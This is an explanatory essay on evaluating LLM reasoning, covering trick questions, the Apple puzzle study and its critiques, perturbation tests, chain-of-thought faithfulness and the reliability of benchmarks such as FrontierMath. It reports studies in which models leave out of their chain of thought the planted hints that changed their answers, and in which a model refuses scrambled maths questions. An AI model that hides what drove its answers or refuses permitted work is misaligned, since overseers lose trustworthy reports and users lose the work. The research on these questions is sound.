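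The weakness extends beyond the viral question. Li, Zhang and colleagues also wrote 100 everyday scenarios with an unstated requirement and tested ten models on them in July 2026. When the requirement was that an object be present, as with the car, the models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 scored only 47%. On average, the models chose driving 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Some models did much better, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never overlooked a requirement.

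*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results on 1,145 questions that hide an impossible premise among numbers, such as a request to plan how to transport water with a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time. But Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong model had got wrong, so these rates don't describe everyday use. The models often answered correctly when asked about the same facts without the misleading task. Wu and colleagues conclude that the problem is elicitation rather than a lack of competence.

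Newer models seem to handle the original question. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 all recommended driving, on one attempt each. One attempt can mislead, however. GPT-5.5 recommended walking in one Opper poll and driving in another, where the distance was 100 metres. The question has also been famous since February, so developers may have trained on it, as they apparently did with "strawberry". A correct answer can also come from a general preference for driving, so it may not show reasoning.

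### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known negative result about reasoning models came from a controlled study. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step.

The models had to solve four puzzles by writing out every move, without tools, and a simulator checked the moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The other two involve swapping two colours of checkers along a line and rearranging stacks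 of blocks.

The researchers analysed 25 samples per model at each size. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for both. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models also started to write less, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

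Zero successes in 25 attempts puts the success rate below about 11%, but doesn't prove that success is impossible. The same collapse appeared across models and puzzles, which makes the evidence much stronger than a single failure would be.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the test. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted those puzzles as failures. This was a mistake, and they removed the puzzles from a revised version. The mistake doesn't explain the whole result, because the models were already failing with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

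Lawsen also argued that models hit limits on answer length or stopped early to avoid them. One model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. But at about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before that. Running out of space also doesn't explain why, as Shojaee and colleagues report, the first illegal move with eight disks typically came around move 40.

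Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably in the training data. Both points seem partly right, since the models could produce the method but could not write out hundreds of steps without an error.

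Even a small error rate can make a model fail at long puzzles. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally good at every step. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested newer models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels and found the same collapse as the number of moves grew. The results fitted a formula for accumulating small random errors, which the paper takes as evidence against a failure of reasoning. Accumulated errors are a weaker explanation for failures on River Crossing, because its solutions are short.

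*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) retested both puzzles, with mixed results. Models still struggled at around eight disks even when they could work in stages, so output limits don't fully explain their failures. But they solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when given solvable versions. This does not quite settle the dispute, because large versions need a boat that holds four, which Shojaee and colleagues say makes them a different kind of puzzle.

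Similar collapses still occur in much stronger models when they have no tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on an artificial task with an adjustable number of steps. From the lowest setting to the highest, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 10 out of 10 to 1 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 6 out of 10 to 0 out of 100. Being able to write and run code raised accuracy to 88%, so the collapse matters much less to someone whose model can do that.

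### How the study became an anecdote

Most people learned of the Apple study from headlines. The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (9 June 2025) quoted the phrase "pretty devastating" below its headline. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) said the findings suggest these systems "aren't truly reasoning at all".

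These versions leave out the conditions needed to interpret the result. The study covered four puzzles, with no tools, and found a middle range of difficulty in which reasoning models did better than ordinary ones. Its limitations section describes the puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". Without those details, readers can't tell a study based on many samples from a screenshot of AI failing a children's puzzle. Journalists share the blame with the researchers, who chose the title and wrote of possible "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

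Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, described the Apple study as a more thorough example of the trick questions that expose failings in language models. That description is fair. The study is useful because it is thorough enough to show where failures begin and how they grow, and to let critics find its unsolvable puzzles.

### Why simple failures matter

*The Carwash Test*, a website that put a version of the car wash question to dozens of systems in spring 2026, argues that many deployed systems get no second turn, so the first answer is the one that gets used. This is its reply to the common objection that the question is too trivial to matter. It is also a good argument for taking failures of elicitation seriously, because a user who doesn't know that a question is tricky won't know to add the instructions that would fix the answer.

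The website goes too far in claiming that a system which can synthesise a legal brief but fails this question "hasn't demonstrated reasoning". By the same standard, more than a quarter of the people in Opper's survey haven't demonstrated reasoning either. The failure does show that ability is uneven. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a new proof for an Erdős problem. A month later, GPT-5.2 got the car wash question wrong in all ten of Wunderlich's attempts. The two tests used different versions of the model, and Wunderlich's default settings may have allowed less reasoning. Still, a manager who had read about the proof would probably have assumed that the model would get the car wash question right.

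A model can also recognise a problem and still not act on it. In Wu and colleagues' test, GLM-5.1 went along with the impossible request in 86% of the cases where it had noticed the trap. An agent that behaves this way could note in its reasoning that a payment looks wrong and still make the payment.

Occasional failures are especially easy to miss. A system that fails 2% of the time has a 67% chance of completing 20 trial runs without an error, but at 10,000 requests a day it will make about 200 mistakes daily. Wunderlich considers the 15 models that were right only some of the time the most dangerous because they can pass an evaluation and then fail in use.

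A fix that works in testing may still fail in deployment. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Jo's instructions about situation, task, action and result on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Used alone, they produced the right answer to the car wash question 100 times out of 100, which puts the failure rate below 3%. Inside two versions of a long prompt from a real product, the same instructions produced the right answer 6 times out of 20 with one version and 0 times out of 20 with the other.

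## Whether a correct answer shows reasoning

A model may recommend driving to the car wash because it reasoned about the car or because it simply tends to recommend driving. The answer is correct either way, so saying that a model answered correctly is a weaker claim than saying that it reasoned, meaning that it reached its conclusion through steps that follow from one another. People who agree that a model answered correctly in a famous demonstration often disagree about whether it reasoned, or whether that matters.

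### Outcome against process

Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who posted about the Erdős problems, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than to discount results because of how models reach them. On this view, reasoning in practice means solving new problems. The Jacobian counterexample fits this view well because anyone can check that the map sends two points to the same place, so the conjecture is false no matter how Alpöge and Claude found the map.

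The view is less helpful for predicting what the model will solve next. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on a set of visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts. A shortcut that gave correct answers on those puzzles will fail on any puzzle where the intended rule gives a different answer. Mitchell therefore wants "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things".

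Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, raises a similar objection to FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Its designers said that solving the problems demands deep understanding and creative insight. Fodor replies that this may be true of people but not of language models, especially since the benchmark scores only the final answer. A chess computer set a precedent in the 1990s when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by brute-force search. Its method was nothing like a grandmaster's, and it worked on positions that nobody had seen before but was useless for anything except chess.

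How a system reaches an answer matters because it determines which other problems the system can solve, but the process doesn't have to resemble human thought. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, avoids the disputed word "reasoning" and asks that a system apply an algorithm reliably.

Altered versions of a problem can help test whether a model has a general method. Suppose a model solves a well-known problem. It may have a general method that solves 95% of such problems, or it may have learned a pattern that always works on the original but on only 20% of altered versions. If a reader thinks the two are equally likely, the correct answer only moves the probability of a general method from 50% to 49%, because both make that answer likely. One correct answer to an altered version then raises the probability to 82%, and three raise it to 99%. A wrong answer to the first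 altered version instead lowers it to about 6%. A truly new problem provides the same kind of evidence as an altered version, which is one reason to check whether anyone had already published a solution.

### Clever Hans and the elephants

In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture changed slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the change. The trainer did not know he was giving a signal.

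Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was following unintentional cues from his questioners. Pfungst discovered this by changing conditions that should not affect arithmetic. Hans did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. More performances of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake, because the cues were there every time. An expert's follow-up questions can steer a model in the same way.

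Stories about clever animals are still useful, because some behaviour is too rare to appear in a planned experiment. In *Creative or created* (2007), a study of African elephants, Bates and Byrne set out conditions for using such stories. The observer must record the event immediately, and must be a scientist who knows both the species and the individual animals. They argue that even then a single record is always ambiguous, and that researchers can draw conclusions only from multiple records of the behaviour recurring in similar circumstances. Scientists have used this approach to study deception and tool use in primates, and new ways of foraging in birds.

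A saved transcript meets the first condition better than any field notes could. A mathematician who knows the subject and has used the model for months meets the second better than a stranger with a screenshot. Most anecdotes about AI fail the third, which requires repeated observations. This is harder to excuse than in research on elephants, where a behaviour may take years to recur, because anyone with access to a model can give it 20 similar problems in an afternoon. Even a large collection can mislead if every record contains the same hidden cue, as happened with Hans. For this reason, Bates and Byrne also wanted to use their collected anecdotes to design experiments.

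### Altering the question

The nearest equivalent of Pfungst's experiment is to change a question in ways that should make no difference to someone who understands it. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did this with 100 school word problems from GSM8K. They turned each problem into a template and generated 50 versions with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra clauses, some of which affected the answer and some of which did not. These are the percentages correct for three of the 25 models:

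| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, o1-preview had to add up a bill at current prices, and the question included the detail that prices had been 10% lower the year before. It calculated last year's bill, $261.90, instead of this year's, $291. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

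The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it looks. The score of o1-preview varied by about 1.8 points from one altered set of 100 questions to another, so its 96.0 on the originals could be partly luck. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The altered questions contained larger numbers, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had said, and after allowing for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. One small model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the altered questions when it could write a program to do the sums, so its problem was probably arithmetic. For two others, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except learned patterns. A test with 100 templates can easily miss a small drop, so their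 results don't show that the other 12 models were unaffected.

Their criticism also doesn't address the irrelevant clauses, which lowered accuracy far more. Two additional relevant clauses barely affected o1-preview, so it could handle a longer calculation, but it seems to have had trouble telling which facts mattered. School problems rarely include useless numbers, so a model trained on them could learn to use every number it sees. This habit would produce correct answers until a problem included an irrelevant number.

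Newer models are much better at ignoring irrelevant information, though the improvement is uneven. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models a series of updates to a reasoning problem. In its easier set, GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after 0.9% of irrelevant updates, compared with 36.2% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. But *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that an unrelated chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score on 11 tests by 19.3%, and unrelated documents lowered it by 7.6%.

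Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, altered the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in a different way. They kept the mathematics the same but scrambled the text in 13 ways, for example by reversing the words or writing them in a zigzag across a grid. In nearly every case they also told the model how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two smaller open-weight models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer, and refusals don't measure mathematical ability.

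These results show that the best models don't depend on the usual appearance of a problem. They are weaker evidence that the models aren't recalling answers, because the AIME problems and their answers are public, so a model could unscramble the text, recognise the problem and remember the answer. The failures are ambiguous too, since many of the alterations split words into single letters, and models' trouble with these has little to do with their ability to reason.

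A better test for recall is to change the problem so that the old answer is wrong. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made subtle changes to the conditions of familiar elementary problems in Chinese, and leading models of the time lost more than half their performance. Some may have treated the change as a typing error and answered the question the user seemed to intend. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) added a premise to competition problems that contradicted the rest, so that no solution existed. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small reasoning model, never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem.

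Altered questions can therefore add a lot of evidence to a published transcript of a school or competition problem, if the same model is still available. They help less with research problems. A tester can't change the numbers in the Jacobian conjecture and look up the new answer, so they would have to find related problems and check the results from scratch.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

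A model's published chain of thought can leave out something that changed its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested for this by planting hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favoured a certain option or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length and detail are not signs of a faithful account.

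Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a reader who sees only the answer misses most of them. All these rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

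These rates determine how much a reader can conclude from silence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that something in the prompt gave the answer away, and then finds no mention of it in the chain of thought. If the model acknowledges such clues 25% of the time, the probability falls only to 43%. If it acknowledges them 89.9% of the time, the probability falls to 9%. (This assumes that a model never mentions a clue it didn't use.)

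*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A remark that a professor favours option C might lead a model to think of a good argument for C, write it down and rely on it. The chain would omit the remark but still report the argument. The logic seems right, though the paper's experiments used small models that were not trained as reasoning models.

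Planted hints may also exaggerate the problem. A model can copy a suggested letter without solving the question, but it probably can't produce a long proof that way. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without hints, partly by asking both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rates for leading models were low, from 0.04% to 2.17%. The paper also found models using plainly illogical steps to simplify their work on problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition.

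Transcripts are better at exposing bad reasoning than at confirming good reasoning. An expert who finds an illogical step knows that the written argument fails, even if the answer is correct. If every step is valid, the expert knows that the argument works, but not that the model needed it to find the answer.

Several experiments suggest that models often don't need their whole chain of thought. Quanta Magazine describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. In another study, strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares the chain to mumbling to jog one's memory. On this hypothesis, the text makes the model more likely to retrieve something useful from its training, and its literal meaning may be incidental.

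The meaning of a chain of thought does seem to matter in some cases. In Jo's car wash experiment, the model's answer always matched the way it had just described the task. The two findings are compatible, since a chain of thought can contain a few steps that determine the answer and many that don't affect it.

Readers also seldom see a model's original chain of thought. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, although Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought for anyone to read. A summary like this can help mathematicians follow the proof, but it is poor evidence of how the model found it, because the editors may have removed false starts and repaired weak steps.

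### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes a competition to test whether such evidence can distinguish robust solutions from brittle ones. Its organisers argue that tests of behaviour alone can't show how a system reaches a correct answer. They cite earlier work that identified circuits, groups of model components that seem to handle one part of a larger problem.

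Ishraq and colleagues entered the competition with a method that reads a model's activations while it processes the question, before it writes anything. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula, on 497 olympiad problems to estimate how long a model would reason about a problem. They predicted that correct answers to the easier problems would survive rewording and other changes. This prediction was right in 28 of 34 cases, compared with 24 for predictions based on question length and 18 for always making the same guess for each model.

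This result is promising, but it is not yet evidence of reasoning. Whenever two models had been assessed on the same problem, either both were robust or both were brittle, so the probe may be detecting the kind of problem rather than the way a model solves it. Ishraq and colleagues had also used the same 34 cases to decide that easier problems should count as robust. On a second set of problems, the easier ones were instead more brittle. When they altered one model's activations to raise or lower the probe's estimate of a problem's difficulty, the model's reasoning did not change in length, so the model may not use the information that the probe detects.

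Golikov and colleagues gave several open-weight models a series of unrelated problems in one prompt and found that accuracy on the last problem fell. While solving it, the models still directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention in the middle and later layers to the earlier problems. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. This is a plausible cause of the errors, but to establish it, the researchers would have to reduce the attention to the earlier problems and see whether accuracy recovered.

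Evidence from a model's activations could eventually show whether a written step affected the answer or whether the model had reached the answer before writing that step, which a transcript alone cannot show. For now, most widely shared anecdotes are about closed models, whose activations only the developer can examine, though outsiders can still reword the question and ask again.

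## What benchmark scores measure and what they miss

Rewording a question and asking a model again is the start of a test, and a benchmark is a larger, stricter version. Its tasks are fixed in advance and every failure counts, so it avoids the reporting bias that weakens anecdotes. Every model also gets the same tasks, so the results can be compared. Anecdotes about a proof from Claude and a proof from GPT-6 Astra usually involve different problems and different people asking, so they can't show which model is better at proofs.

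A good example is FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI runs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, every model gets the same prompt, a Python tool and a limit of one million tokens per problem, and has to submit a short program that returns the answer. Each correct answer earns one point, and wrong or missing answers earn none.

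Even here, test conditions are only roughly equal. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after its usual software kept timing out. OpenAI tested o3 by a different method and got different results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the results may differ because of a stronger harness, more computation or a different subset of the problems.

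### How far chance can move a score

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked. With another selection, the same model would have scored a little higher or lower. If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the typical size of this effect is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model scores 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. If another scores 70% on ten questions, it is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or 14.5 points. The true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the score, so on a very long test of the same kind, the first model would probably score between 76% and 84%, and the second between 42% and 98%. A ten-question test can therefore distinguish a good model from a very poor one, but it can't reliably detect smaller differences.

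Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, originally had 48 private problems, so its scores had wide margins of error. Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro's score as 19%, plus or minus 6 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an earlier record of 13% by GPT-5 Pro, which beat Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, a lead that was not statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in that run and six in another. It solved eight different problems in total, but only four of them both times.

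Readers can compare two models more precisely than these margins suggest, because both models answered the same questions. Only the problems that one model solved and the other missed help to separate them. Suppose one model solves 12 problems that the other misses, and misses 4 that the other solves. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 8% of the time.

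The standard error covers only sampling error. It also assumes that the questions are independent random draws from the larger collection that readers care about, which is rarely true. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used any random selection, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. They give the example of the AIME, which students take without a calculator. Its writers therefore choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle awkward ones.

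Fodor also cites evidence that models tend to do well or badly on several similar questions at once. If the 500 questions above were 50 groups of ten, and a model always got every question in a group right or every one wrong, the standard error would be 5.7 points instead of 1.8.

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the standard error but doesn't correct for leaked questions or wrong answer keys. A model's score on a million questions it had memorised would have a tiny standard error but be useless for predicting how the model does on new ones. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any uncertainty estimate or statistical test.

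### Why scores can be too high

Developers train models on text from the web, where public benchmarks are also posted, so the training data may include the test questions. This is the first argument in Fodor's *Line Goes Up?* (February 2025), which cites a study of seven public datasets in which GPT-4 had learned five well enough to generate accurate samples of the data. On the physics questions in SciEval, a science benchmark, GPT-4 scored 65% when the questions were fixed and public, but 26% when a program generated new ones. The new questions may also have been harder, so exposure during training may not explain the whole gap.

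noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a company blog, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Published accounts of old flaws could have helped Astra on the first test. But if the second test is also harder for other reasons, the 61-point drop overstates how much those accounts helped.

Designers can guard against contamination by keeping some questions secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, with solutions, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of OpenAI's 28 (18%) and ten of Epoch's 20 (50%). Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a similar split for GPT-5.4 Pro, with 25% and 55%. On the easier tiers, where OpenAI has all the problems but not all the solutions, GPT-5.4 Pro did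 better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of them and 42% of the rest. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher on the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch withheld from OpenAI than on the 28 that OpenAI could see. Training on the 28 should have had the opposite effect, so Epoch reasonably saw no evidence of over-fitting. But the 20 may be easier, which could hide a small advantage from seeing the others. Models from companies without access to the problems could test this, because they should show the same gap if it comes from difficulty alone. In any case, GPT-5.2 Pro solved ten problems that OpenAI had never seen.

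A developer can also raise a score without any leak, by training on tasks that resemble the test. Fodor compares this to coaching for IQ tests, which raises people's scores but makes them a worse predictor of performance on other tasks. In one study Fodor cites, several models doubled their performance after training on the practice portions of reading and question-answering benchmarks, but training on some benchmarks lowered scores on others.

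Reasoning models are especially prone to this problem because their training tasks closely resemble benchmark tasks. Kapoor and colleagues note that leading evaluation platforms, such as Harbor, now double as platforms for reinforcement learning. They also warn that chasing scores can make a model less useful. A model that always guesses will do better on multiple-choice medical questions than one that admits uncertainty, but a doctor needs to know when the model is unsure. Training on similar tasks is legitimate and does make a model better at those tasks, but it may not make the model equally good at different ones.

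Even an accurate score may not measure the ability people think it measures. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. The 29 experts who reviewed benchmarks for Bean and colleagues looked for signs of construct validity. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% came with any evidence that they were valid.

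Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and judge it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics. But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a weakness in either. A high score therefore supports claims about word problems more strongly than claims about "logical reasoning". Contamination has probably contributed to the rise in scores, since models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind.

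The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the percentages are approximate. They are still bad enough that a somewhat different count would lead to the same conclusion.

Fodor goes further and concludes that benchmark scores are not a reliable sign of general ability. Part of the evidence comes from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Human experts outscored non-experts by two to one on the easier questions and by four to one on the hardest, but language models did about equally well on both. Fodor infers that the models work differently from people and may be relying on superficial shortcuts. The models do seem to work differently, but it doesn't follow that they rely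 on shortcuts. Some questions may be hard for people because the facts are obscure, and a model trained on much of the scientific literature wouldn't have more trouble with those.

Fodor suspected that models might do well on FrontierMath by guessing numerical answers, but later results in mathematics mostly count against this. Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, which scored 90.2% on the corrected Tier 4, to find the Jacobian counterexample. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6%, had already solved ten open problems with computer-checked proofs. Skill at guessing numbers would not be enough to produce either result. However, Fodor was writing about much weaker models, and it was fair at the time to object that a high score doesn't prove understanding.

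### Why scores can be too low

The same benchmark can also underestimate a model. Kapoor and colleagues give several reasons, starting with cost. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A benchmark of 300 such tasks would cost $6 million for each model. Designers therefore choose shorter tasks and smaller budgets, and learn less about what a model could do with larger ones. In November 2025, Epoch raised FrontierMath's token limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching the old one.

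Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. A website may require proof that the user is human, a service may limit how many requests an agent can send, or a button may not work. A person could fix the problem in a minute, but nobody can do that for hundreds of automated runs, so the run counts as a failure. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked such cases wrong. Grok solved only one problem, so the errors probably made little difference to its standing. Gemini 3 Pro lost three problems in a similar way, which matters more on a test where a single problem has decided the record.

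The harness can matter more than all of this. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they have to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With another harness, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, Astra scored 99.9% and cost less to run ($19,000 instead of $26,000). The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other models on the same harness, while the higher one, which OpenAI used in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is better evidence of what Astra can do.

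Finally, the questions or the answer key may be wrong. In January 2026, Epoch found that faults in two Tier 4 problems had caused correct answers from several OpenAI models to be marked wrong. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that AI-assisted checking had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch had addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Epoch as saying that other major benchmarks have comparable error rates, which, if true, is a reason to doubt their scores too.

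These errors probably distorted a forecast. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the benchmark, in which the share of problems solved at least once was levelling off below 50%. All models together had solved 57%, and Epoch estimated that even many more runs would leave the total below 70%. But if about a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician might not have scored much above 70%. Some problems that seemed beyond the models may have had no correct answer that the grader would accept.

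Errors that raise scores can't be assumed to cancel out errors that lower them. One model can gain ten points from familiar questions and lose two to a faulty harness, while another gains two and loses ten. Repairing a benchmark also makes old and new scores incomparable until someone reruns the old models on the repaired version. Kapoor and colleagues add that many faults are discovered only when a stronger model finds a shortcut the designers did not foresee.

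### The rise on FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, two of which it made public. Most came from mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question with an answer a program could check. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, tells the history in an article by henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. At the launch, all models in all their runs had solved only three of the problems. These are some of the scores since then:

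| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected |

The jump from 38% to 83% coincides with a correction of Tier 4 that removed seven problems and changed 12. By a rough calculation, the correction can explain only part of the jump. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% by solving 18 of 48 problems. Suppose it had failed all seven removed problems and all 12 changed ones, but would have solved all 12 once they were corrected. It would then have solved 30 of the 41 remaining private problems, or 73%. The true figure is surely lower, so at least ten points of the jump, and probably far more, came from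 better models.

Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 problems out of 41. It solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved, but missed one that another model had. Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that top scores are too high for the test to separate the best models. A future model can beat Astra by at most one problem, however much better it is, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. With 40 correct answers out of 41, the true success rate on problems of this kind could be as low as about 87%.

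The rise is strong evidence that models became much better at finding answers to hard, specialised problems. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain it, because GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half of the problems that Epoch had kept from OpenAI, and by September models had solved every problem in the corrected set. Joel Hass, who wrote one of the problems GPT-5.2 Pro solved, suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too.

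The evidence about proof is weaker, because Epoch scores only the final answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each solved a problem by the mathematician Jay Pantone using a valid numerical shortcut he had not intended. Ken Ono, another contributor, liked a GPT-5.2 solution overall but found its written explanation lacking in rigour. One problem's author suspected that models were getting it wrong because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. By September 2026 this had changed in at least one case. Pantone, who also wrote the last unsolved problem, said that Astra's solution was close to the intended one, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

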